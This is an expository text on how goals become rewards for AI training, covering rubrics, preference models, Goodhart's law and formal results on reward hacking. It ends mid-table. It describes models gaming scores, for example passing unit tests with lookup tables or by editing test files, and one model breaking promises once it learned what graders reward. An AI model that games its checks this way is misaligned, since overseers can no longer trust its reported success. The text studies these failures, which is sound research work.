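A designer can always combine several rewards into one number by adding them with weights, which is the simplest defence of a single number, but a weighted sum can't express a preference for balance. Suppose three policies score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided policies always scores at least 5 and the balanced one always scores 4, so no choice of weights makes the balanced policy best. The designer could instead score each policy by the lower of its two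 totals. This score is still one number, but it is no longer a sum of rewards for separate steps, so the agent would again need to remember what it had earned so far.

The canteen and the balanced policy don't refute the proposal by Silver and colleagues, because an agent could become intelligent by pursuing a goal that has a Markov reward, even if many other goals have none. The objection from Vamplew and colleagues matters more to someone who wants the agent to pursue her particular goal. If she already knows how many minutes of delay she would accept to avoid a given risk, she can usually combine the two in a single reward without losing anything. If she doesn't know, she has to invent a figure before training starts, and the agent will trade delay against risk at that rate whether or not it reflects what she wants.

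## How is a qualitative goal turned into a score?

Suppose a company wants its language model to give parents good medical advice, and a mother writes that her two-year-old has a fever. Before the company can train the model by reward, a designer has to decide how many points each possible answer deserves.

Decision analysis, the applied study of difficult choices, has a procedure for turning a qualitative goal into a score. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in the 1970s for people whose options differ in several respects, such as cost, noise and safety. The decision-maker names her objectives, chooses a measure for each, sets scales and weights, and combines the results. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use a similar procedure to design a reward for a learning agent. They start from Keeney's advice to decide what one values before looking at the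 options.

### Naming the objectives

The designer lists everything she wants from an answer and asks why each item matters. In Shi and Knox's driving example, avoiding traffic and roadworks both matter because they save time, so the designer replaces them with "minimise time". In the medical case, listing danger signs matters because a seriously ill child should reach a hospital quickly. Giving the right dose matters because the child should be more comfortable and come to no harm. Plain words matter because the mother has to understand the advice and would like to worry less.

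A designer who thinks only about the mother may forget the emergency department's interest in not seeing every child with a mild fever. If she leaves that objective out, a model loses no points for sending everyone to hospital. Later steps will not correct the omission, because they only work on the objectives she has named.

### Finding something to measure

The company cannot see whether the child recovered. Shi and Knox call the measurable stand-ins "outcome variables" and suggest a remedy for each of three common problems:

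- If nothing measurable corresponds to an objective, the designer breaks it into more concrete parts.
- If the measurement comes too late for training, she substitutes something earlier in the chain of causes.
- If an agent could game the measure, she uses several different ones, so that gaming them all at once would require behaviour close to what she meant.

The medical case has the second problem. The child's recovery takes days, but training needs a score within minutes, so the designer checks whether the answer lists the danger signs. She assumes that a mother who receives the list will read it and act on it. An answer with thirty danger signs in alphabetical order would pass the check but might not help anyone.

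Shi and Knox also give an algorithm for removing redundant measures. The designer draws a diagram of which variables cause which, and can leave out a variable if the chosen measures already cover all its causes. The algorithm finds the cheapest adequate set, but it relies on the diagram being correct. If tired parents misread doses and the diagram omits tiredness, the designer may conclude that a correct dose in the answer guarantees that the child receives the correct dose.

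### Scales and weights

Next, the designer needs a scale for each measure. Ellis-Braithwaite, Lock and colleagues (2013) describe three kinds that software engineers use in *Towards an Approach for Analysing the Strategic Alignment of Software Requirements*: signs such as "+" and "++", subjective numbers such as −100 to 100, and measured quantities. They favour measured quantities because people can check them against events later, though they cite studies in which practitioners found subjective scores far easier to supply. To measure clarity, the designer could ask a judge for a mark out of ten or count how many test readers can state the correct dose afterwards. Counting takes more work, but it can show that an answer she thought was clear was not.

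She must also decide how much each part of a scale is worth. Ellis-Braithwaite and colleagues discuss an ambulance that may arrive after 8, 14 or 16 minutes. A 14-minute target does not specify how much better 8 is or how much worse 16 is. They also warn that meeting a target may be pointless if nobody has worked out what it is for.

Weights depend on these scales. Suppose the designer gives safety a weight of 3 and clarity a weight of 1, but the model's answers all score between 0.95 and 1 on safety and between 0.2 and 0.9 on clarity. Differences in safety can then change the total by at most $3 \times 0.05 = 0.15$ points, while differences in clarity can change it by up to $1 \times 0.7 = 0.7$, so clarity will decide most comparisons despite its lower weight. Decision analysts therefore ask how much it is worth to move each objective from its worst realistic level to its best, rather than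 which objective is more important in general.

A similar problem can arise when an automated judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may correctly score satisfied criteria above unsatisfied ones, but with a wider gap for some criteria than for others. If it gives 0.9 for danger signs when they are included and 0.1 when they are missing, but only 0.6 or 0.4 for plain words, danger signs affect the total four times as much as plain words, even with equal weights.

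To find the weights, Shi and Knox repeatedly ask an expert to choose the better of two invented outcomes. A paediatrician might prefer an answer that gives the danger signs but no dose to one that gives the dose but no danger signs. That choice rules out all weights that count the dose more than the danger signs. The algorithm picks each new question to cut the remaining possibilities roughly in half. With two weights that add up to 1, ten exact halvings would locate them to within about a thousandth. The number of questions grows only a little faster than the number of weights.

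The answers can never contradict one another, because the algorithm only asks questions that earlier answers have left open. Shi and Knox count this consistency as a benefit, but it also means the procedure can't reveal that an expert's views are inconsistent. Their work is theoretical and includes no experiment, so it is still unknown how well the procedure works with real experts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a finished reward agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the measure may mislead designers if her stated preferences differ from her actual ones.

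Finally, the designer must combine the scores, usually by adding them. Keeney and Raiffa showed that a weighted sum is correct only if her preferences between gambles depend on the chances for each objective separately, not on which results occur together. This is a strong condition, and the medical case violates it because a correct dose is worth little if the answer names the wrong medicine. Shi and Knox choose a sum mainly because it is easy to compute with and interpret.

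### Learning the score from comparisons

The designer can avoid lists and weights by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains with the reward model's score as its reward.

It usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is

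$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons and a lead of 2 wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising

$$\sum \ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

over all the pairs. As with utilities, the zero point is arbitrary.

The formula assumes that one number per answer is enough to explain everybody's choices. If $A$ beats $B$ 73% of the time and $B$ beats $C$ 73% of the time, the formula implies that $A$ beats $C$ 88% of the time. But if raters prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, each by two to one, the best fit gives all three the same score. It therefore predicts an even split in every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

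The formula also treats raters as interchangeable. If half the parents strongly prefer two calm sentences and half strongly prefer a full page, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if nobody cared about length. And the formula treats departures from the scores as random noise. If raters systematically choose the longer answer when they are in a hurry, the reward model learns that length is part of quality. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models tend to pick up superficial features, including length, formatting and raters' biases, and need large numbers of comparisons.

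With comparisons, the designer doesn't have to state weights, but the reward model still makes trade-offs, and she can't easily inspect them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives this opacity as a main reason for scoring answers against written criteria instead.

### A checklist as a reward

A rubric is a weighted checklist, often written separately for each question. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues compute the reward as

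$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. With a single criterion, "the answer is correct", this becomes pass-or-fail scoring.

In their experiments, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers chose the weights 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand. They phrased pitfalls positively, so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. Here is a five-criterion rubric for the feverish child with those weights, applied to three imaginary answers:

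| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the danger signs that need urgent care | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the right dose for the child's weight | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor if the fever continues | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses plain words | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin, which is unsafe for young children | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
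| **Reward** | | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 | 3.0/3.9 = 0.77 |

Answers A and B tie because the weights for follow-up advice and plain words add up to the weight for danger signs. Answer C scores highest even though it recommends a dangerous drug. If these were the three attempts in a GRPO group, training would make C more likely and the others less likely. In versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation, C's lead of 0.03 would have the same effect on training as a lead of 0.5. A doctor would probably rank C last. The designer could make the scores do the same by raising the weight of the aspirin criterion, but only if she notices the problem.

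Research groups differ even in how they treat penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a formula that subtracts a penalty when the mistake occurs, divides by the sum of the positive weights only, and raises any negative result to 0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one that gives credit for avoiding the mistake and divides by the sum of all the weights, which here gives the same numbers as the table. A model that refuses to answer has avoided recommending aspirin, so it scores $0.9/3.9 = 0.23$ under the credit formula and 0 under the penalty formula. An answer that recommends aspirin in plain words and does nothing else scores 0.08 under the credit formula. Under the penalty formula it would score −0.2, which is raised to 0, so it ties with the refusal.

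The designer can also give the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single mark out of ten. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways on about 20,000 medical questions, and the single mark worked best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model trained on the single mark scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's mark without a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question.

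The same judge model, GPT-4o mini, scored the answers in training and in the final test, so the trained model may partly have learned what that judge scores highly. But a similar method also improved results by up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions, which have a fixed answer key. In a smaller comparison, rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9%, against 34.8% for rubrics written by people and 32.0% for rubrics written without reference answers. So knowing a good answer seems to have mattered more than whether a person wrote the criteria. Models can also learn to satisfy a rubric without giving better answers.

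### One set of runs, two results

The scoring rule affects what researchers report about a model as well as what the model learns. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across emails and bank records. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. An earlier version of the test used only pass-or-fail scoring. The new version has about 27 checkpoints per task, so that near misses earn something, and reports two figures. As *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them, for task scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1 on $N$ tasks,

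$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

The first is the average score, and the second is the percentage of tasks with full marks. Both come from the same runs:

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

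Opus 4.7 is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on full completion, but GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher on partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that the Claude models' advantage over GPT-5.5 lies in finishing tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar reversal. Its largest model fully completed 21.2% of tasks and earned 53.3% partial credit, which puts it ahead of Opus 4.8 on one measure and behind on the other, though different teams tested the two models.

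The better measure depends on how the agent will be used. An employee who checks the expense claim herself benefits from a draft that is 90% right, but if the agent submits the claim unattended, one wrong amount may get it rejected. Partial credit also depends on how the designers divided the task into checkpoints, because that division is another set of weights.

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all ten right is $p^{10}$, which is 0.1% when $p$ is 0.5, 11% when $p$ is 0.8 and 60% when $p$ is 0.95. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many "emergent abilities", which seem to appear abruptly once language models reach a certain size, come from such measures. When they scored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were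 wrong, the improvement looked gradual.

Du and colleagues replied in 2024 that, even under continuous measures, models do no better than chance on some tasks until their training loss (their error in predicting text) falls below a threshold. The choice of metric therefore explains some of the sudden jumps but probably not all of them. A jump that comes from the metric can still matter, since someone who needs all ten steps done gets little from a model that usually completes eight.

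The same choice arises in training. He and colleagues trained versions of the language model Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, using a different reward for each version. Their test counted an answer as correct only if it met every criterion. The untrained model scored 51.4%, the model trained with an all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1%, and the model rewarded for the fraction of criteria met scored 53.6%. The all-or-nothing model's advantage is unsurprising, because its reward matched the test. On instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, however, the fractional model scored 64.4% and the all-or-nothing model 56.4%. He and colleagues report 55.7% for a model trained with an even mixture of the two rewards, but the three category scores they list for it average 52.8%, so its place in the ranking is uncertain.

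### Can people write what they want?

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people who are not AI experts find a goal easier to write correctly than a reward. In the main study, 15 participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a machine stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they tried to write a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour they saw. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, and a reward was a table of points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true.

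Of the 45 goals, 8 were correct (18%), compared with 21 of the 45 rewards (47%). The most common mistake in the goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task. For example, a participant might list "the robot is holding the suitcase" even though the robot puts it down at the end, so no plan can satisfy the whole list. Participants were describing a procedure, and a reward can give points for its intermediate steps.

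The gap mostly disappeared in two follow-up studies. When the videos showed which facts became false along the way, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right, a difference of one answer in fifteen. When 15 others gave points only for facts, not actions, they got 67% of both goals and rewards right. The original gap therefore probably came from how the study presented the task.

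The marking also favoured rewards. A reward counted as correct if it made the intended behaviour optimal, even if other behaviour was equally good under it, whereas an incomplete goal counted as wrong. By the study's formal definition, even a table of zeros would be a correct reward, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Without the rewards that allowed other behaviour, 38% of rewards would have been correct, still a higher share than for goals.

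Most participants in the main study (87%) nevertheless found goals easier to write than rewards. Writing goals took 82 seconds on average, and writing rewards took 149. All the tasks were small, with six or seven facts and no chance events, so the results may not hold for tasks like medical advice, where a person could not list every relevant fact. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

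Experts also struggle to turn a goal into a score. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning specialists, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same in all eight driving projects whose researchers described their process. Those researchers wrote a weighted sum and adjusted it until the system drove acceptably.

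Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in the field an hour to design a reward for a simple simulated animal. The animal lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The real measure of success was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry. Participants assigned points to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They could have given 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and the available algorithms could have learned from that. Almost all added something else, and 53% submitted a reward whose best policy differed from the intended one in at least some layouts.

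Most participants (83%) mistakenly rated how good each state was without adding up the points the agent would collect over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty because that seemed fairly good. The highest-scoring policy was then to stay at the water and drink forever.

Trial and error also fitted the rewards to particular learning algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate computer experiment, the rankings of 5,196 rewards under two different discount factors were almost uncorrelated. A designer who picks the reward that trains best with one algorithm may therefore have to start again when she changes to another. The study used a single grid world and mostly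 student participants, so its percentages may not apply to industrial teams. But if people can get a four-number reward wrong on a small grid, there is little reason to be confident in a twenty-item medical rubric.

The layout of the grid also affected the results. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, but when they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. Booth and colleagues take this as support for an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so an agent should treat it as evidence of what she wants in those situations and act cautiously in others.

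## Why does pursuing a score pull it away from what was meant?

A designer can check a reward against hundreds of examples, agree with it every time, and still end up with an agent that does something she never wanted. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, where he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control something. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

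Neither wording explains why this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- Regressional. Every imperfect score contains some error, so choosing high scores also means choosing large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal. The score follows the goal in ordinary conditions, but pursuing it leads to unusual conditions where it doesn't. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
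- Causal. Someone raises the score in a way that has no effect on the goal, like a teacher who alters her pupils' marks.
- Adversarial. Someone with different aims exploits the score.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a model writes many answers to the mother whose child has a fever, and a judge scores each one. Let $V$ be an answer's true quality and $X$ the judge's error, so that the score is $M = V + X$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the expected quality of an answer with score $m$ is

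$$E[V \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, m,$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the other 2 points are error.

This is disappointing but does no harm, because a higher score still means a better answer on average. *Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to overcome, since anyone who knows the size of the error can discount the score to account for it. Discounting can change which answer looks best when some scores are noisier than others. With a quality variance of 1, a score of 4 from a judge whose error variance is also 1 implies a quality of 2. A score of 3 from a judge with an error variance of 0.25 implies 3/1.25 = 2.4, so the company should prefer the lower-scoring answer.

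The result depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, as with financial losses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when someone keeps only the answers that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold, assuming that error is independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of the true quality is sufficiently lighter, the average quality of the surviving answers approaches the average of all answers as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error instead shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality rises without bound.

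To see how different the two cases are, suppose true quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In one case, the error has the same distribution. In the other, the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number $x$ with probability $1/x^2$.

| Answers kept | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 17% | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| Top 8% | 1.31 | 0.66 |
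| Top 1% | 1.88 | 0.21 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.80 | 0.02 |

With the heavy-tailed error, an answer needs a score of about 100 to reach the top 0.01%. An error that large occurs once in 10,000 answers, whereas a true quality of even 10 practically never occurs, so nearly every answer at the top is an ordinary one that the judge badly overrated. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reports a similar split. The effect is very weak when the error is normally distributed, but when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

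Kwa and colleagues also looked at the scores of two open reward models, which predict human preferences. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. If the errors were also independent of quality, choosing higher scores should have kept improving the answers. But other researchers had found that pursuing a reward model's score eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error depends on quality.

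In their example, this dependence is enough to ruin the selection. A judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but is unreliable about middling ones. Quality is again normal with variance 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality lies between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. An answer can score 6 or more because its quality is that high, which happens about once in a billion answers, or because it is a middling answer with a large error. The error must be at least 5, which happens to about one middling answer in 160. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the answers that pass falls to zero, so a judge whose errors average to zero at every level of quality can still be useless for picking the best answer.

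### Leaving something out

Besides containing random error, a score can omit something its designer values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so once those are used up, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

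Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. Two attributes are enough for the example, revenue $a$ and well-being $b$. Suppose the designers value the sum of the two, and users' limited attention imposes the constraint $a^2 + b^2 \le 100$, with neither attribute below zero. Well-being starts high, and the system receives reward only for revenue.

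| Revenue (the score) | Well-being | Sum (what the designer values) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the designer gains, because giving up a little well-being brings in a lot of revenue. The trade gets steadily worse, and by the end the system has given up its last 2.8 points of well-being for 0.4 of revenue.

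Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one of them were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in the objective.

The size of the loss depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. In the table, well-being stops at zero and the designer loses only 2.4 points from her starting point. Suppose instead that well-being has no floor and that $a$ points of revenue reduce it from 10 to $10 - a^2/10$. The sum of the two is 12.5 when revenue is 5, but −10 when revenue is 20 and −110 when it is 40. In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if every large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any fixed incomplete objective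 eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. This typically holds when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it there already is.

The theorem assumes that everything the person values competes for resources and that the robot optimises without limit. The first assumption is reasonable for a screen with room for ten posts, but less so for an answer about a fever, where working out the right dose may also make the explanation clearer. If the things a person values help one another, leaving one out of the score may do little harm.

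Omission fits best under the extremal form in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Revenue is a good guide to the sum near the starting point and stops being one only because the system moves so far from that point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, but it would have to identify them first. Or the designer could keep revising the objective, each time rewarding the attributes that currently give her the most value for the resources they use. In the two-attribute case, she would reward revenue until it reached 7.1 and then stop the system. They prove that such revisions improve the outcome if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. But she has to know how much well-being is left, and she may have omitted well-being from the objective because she could not measure it.

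### Raising the indicator without the outcome

A score can also fail because the agent changes something that was correlated with success but didn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that may learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. If a company picks the longest of ten answers written by people who didn't know length would be the criterion, it will probably get an informative one. But a model trained to write longer answers can add padding, and then length no longer indicates quality.

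Manheim and Garrabrant describe this structure with a shared cause $X$, in this case how informative the answer is. Length equals $X$ plus noise, and quality equals $X$ plus separate noise. Length and quality are correlated across all answers but unrelated among equally informative ones, so lengthening an answer without adding information does not improve its quality.

Pursuing a score can pull it away from what was meant even when nobody misunderstands the causes. A planner might correctly measure which hillside is windiest, then build a hundred windmills there that slow the wind and make her measurements out of date.

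The adversarial form adds someone who looks for these gaps. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it, which the authorities hadn't considered. The social scientist Donald Campbell similarly wrote of official statistics that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

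Deliberate exploitation of a score, such as farming cobras to collect a bounty, grows when people can profit from it, while random error does not. A forecast based on past errors can therefore be far too optimistic once an agent has learned how the score works. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledged this limitation of its own results in 2022, when it judged the models it studied too weak to manipulate their reward models. The late version of o3 broke its promise far more often after learning that graders reward completion, which suggests that some later models do take account of what their graders reward.

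### Proxies that can never mislead

Given all these ways to fail, a designer might want a guarantee that an agent that improves by the proxy never gets worse by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when such a guarantee is possible. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected totals that policy $\pi$ collects under two rewards. The rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

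$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks a policy above one that is better under the true objective, though it may rate the two as equal.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable. When it scores one outcome above another, the gap is at least one point, and a clean kitchen can at most make up that gap, so the owner never prefers the lower-scoring outcome. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic alone above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more.

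A proxy can also safely ignore differences in value if they are small enough. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks a clean attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above a clean kitchen, so it is hackable.

These safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable when the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. But suppose one policy has a 10% chance of cleaning only the attic and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first has a proxy score of 0.1 and a true score of 0.1, and the second has a proxy score of 0 and a true score of 1, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

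Skalse and colleagues prove that this is true in general. If the set of policies contains some policy together with every small adjustment of its probabilities, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A proxy that ranks every policy correctly is no easier to get right than the true reward, and an agent can learn nothing from a proxy that values all policies equally.

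The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected total is a sum of the reward for each action in each state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. Each total therefore increases fastest in one direction of change in these frequencies. If one walker wants to go north and another wants to go north-east, a step to the west-north-west helps the first and sets back the second. There is always such a step unless the two want to go in exactly the same direction or one of them doesn't care. Likewise, if the frequencies can be changed slightly in every direction, some change raises the total under one reward and lowers it under the other, which makes the two rewards hackable.

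The result is different for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects Skalse and colleagues' theorem for this case. As long as the policies' frequencies don't all lie on a single line, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither indifferent nor equivalent to it. But a language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts these probabilities by small amounts, so the theorem about rich sets is more relevant. Skalse and colleagues show that this theorem still applies if the designer considers only policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy.

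The theorem proves only that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, not that training will ever move from the better policy to the worse, or that the difference between them will be large. By this definition, a proxy that is off by a millionth of a point in one state is hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is conservative and suggest looking for proxies that are approximately safe, or safe under limited optimisation.

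### Staying close to known behaviour

One way to weaken the demand is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers two, a reference policy and the trained policy, and proves under its assumptions that its repaired reward is unhackable on that pair. The designer can then rely on the repaired reward when judging whether training improved on the reference.

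Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) use the reference policy to define reward hacking differently. They count a proxy as good if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimises such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. They also bound how much true reward the agent can lose by departing from the reference policy.

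A bound of this kind takes only a few lines to derive. Scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let $r > 0$ be their correlation. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1. Let $w$ be how many times as often the new policy produces a given situation and action as the reference does, and let $D$ be the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the new policy can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{D}$. Therefore

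$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,D}}{r}.$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If the new policy keeps only half of what the reference did and does it twice as often, then $D = 1$ and the true gain is at least $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375$. If it keeps only a fifth and does it five times as often, then $D = 4$ and the bound falls to −0.375. The same proxy gain therefore guarantees a true improvement only if the policy stays close enough to the reference.

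How the designer measures the departure matters. AI companies commonly penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the one they started with, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no better than the original. Such a policy occasionally gives an answer that receives far too high a score, and otherwise behaves normally. If training raises the chance of such an answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is only about 0.006 but $D$ is about 1, so a limit on $D$ would restrict this behaviour much more than a limit on KL divergence.

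This approach lets a designer measure the correlation by having people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. However, the bound does not cover anything the reference policy never does, such as a new trick or a new solution, because $D$ is then infinite.

### Passing the test without meeting the goal

A pass-or-fail test, like a graded score, can diverge from its goal. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls a test sound if every output that passes also meets the goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes.

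Unit tests, which check a program's results on particular inputs, are usually complete but not sound. Suppose a function has to work on a million inputs and the tests check ten. Every correct program passes, but so does one that stores the ten expected results in a table and returns wrong results for every other input.

The pass rate exceeds the true success rate by the rate of false passes minus the rate of false fails. A complete test has no false fails, so the difference is the rate of false passes. If 2% of a model's attempts are real solutions and 6% are lookup tables that pass the test, three quarters of the rewarded attempts are fake. Both kinds get a reward of 1, so the reward does not favor real solutions. If training increases both in the same proportion until every attempt passes, the model will have a perfect score and a true success rate of 25%.

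An unsound test can still be useful if cheating takes enough work. Sunehag compares the least work needed to pass with the least work needed to pass and also meet the goal. If passing alone takes less, every way to pass with the least work fails the goal. Suppose a real solution takes 200 lines of code and a lookup table takes one line per test. With ten tests, the table is much shorter. With 300, it is longer than the real solution, so a model that looks for the shortest program that passes will write the real one, even though a table would still pass. This works only if the designer has thought of every easy way to cheat. A program that edits the test file may take three lines however many tests there are.

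A designer can also turn a graded score into a test by setting a pass mark, but the test may not be sound. On the rubric for the feverish child, the answer that recommended aspirin scored 0.77 and the two others scored 0.74. A pass mark of 0.75 would accept only the dangerous answer. A pass mark of 1 would reject that answer, because full marks require avoiding aspirin, but would also reject the other two.

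Some tests are designed so that they can't accept a wrong answer. A program that checks formal proofs, for example, accepts a proof only if it proves the given statement. The designer still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses what she meant.

### How far it pays to push

Yes-or-no tests and graded scores can both be gamed, so grading can't be what separates a score from its goal. To see what grading does contribute, suppose the recommendation system starts with a revenue of 2.8, raises it gradually, and stops as soon as raising it further gains nothing.

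| Objective | Revenue when it stops | Sum of revenue and well-being |
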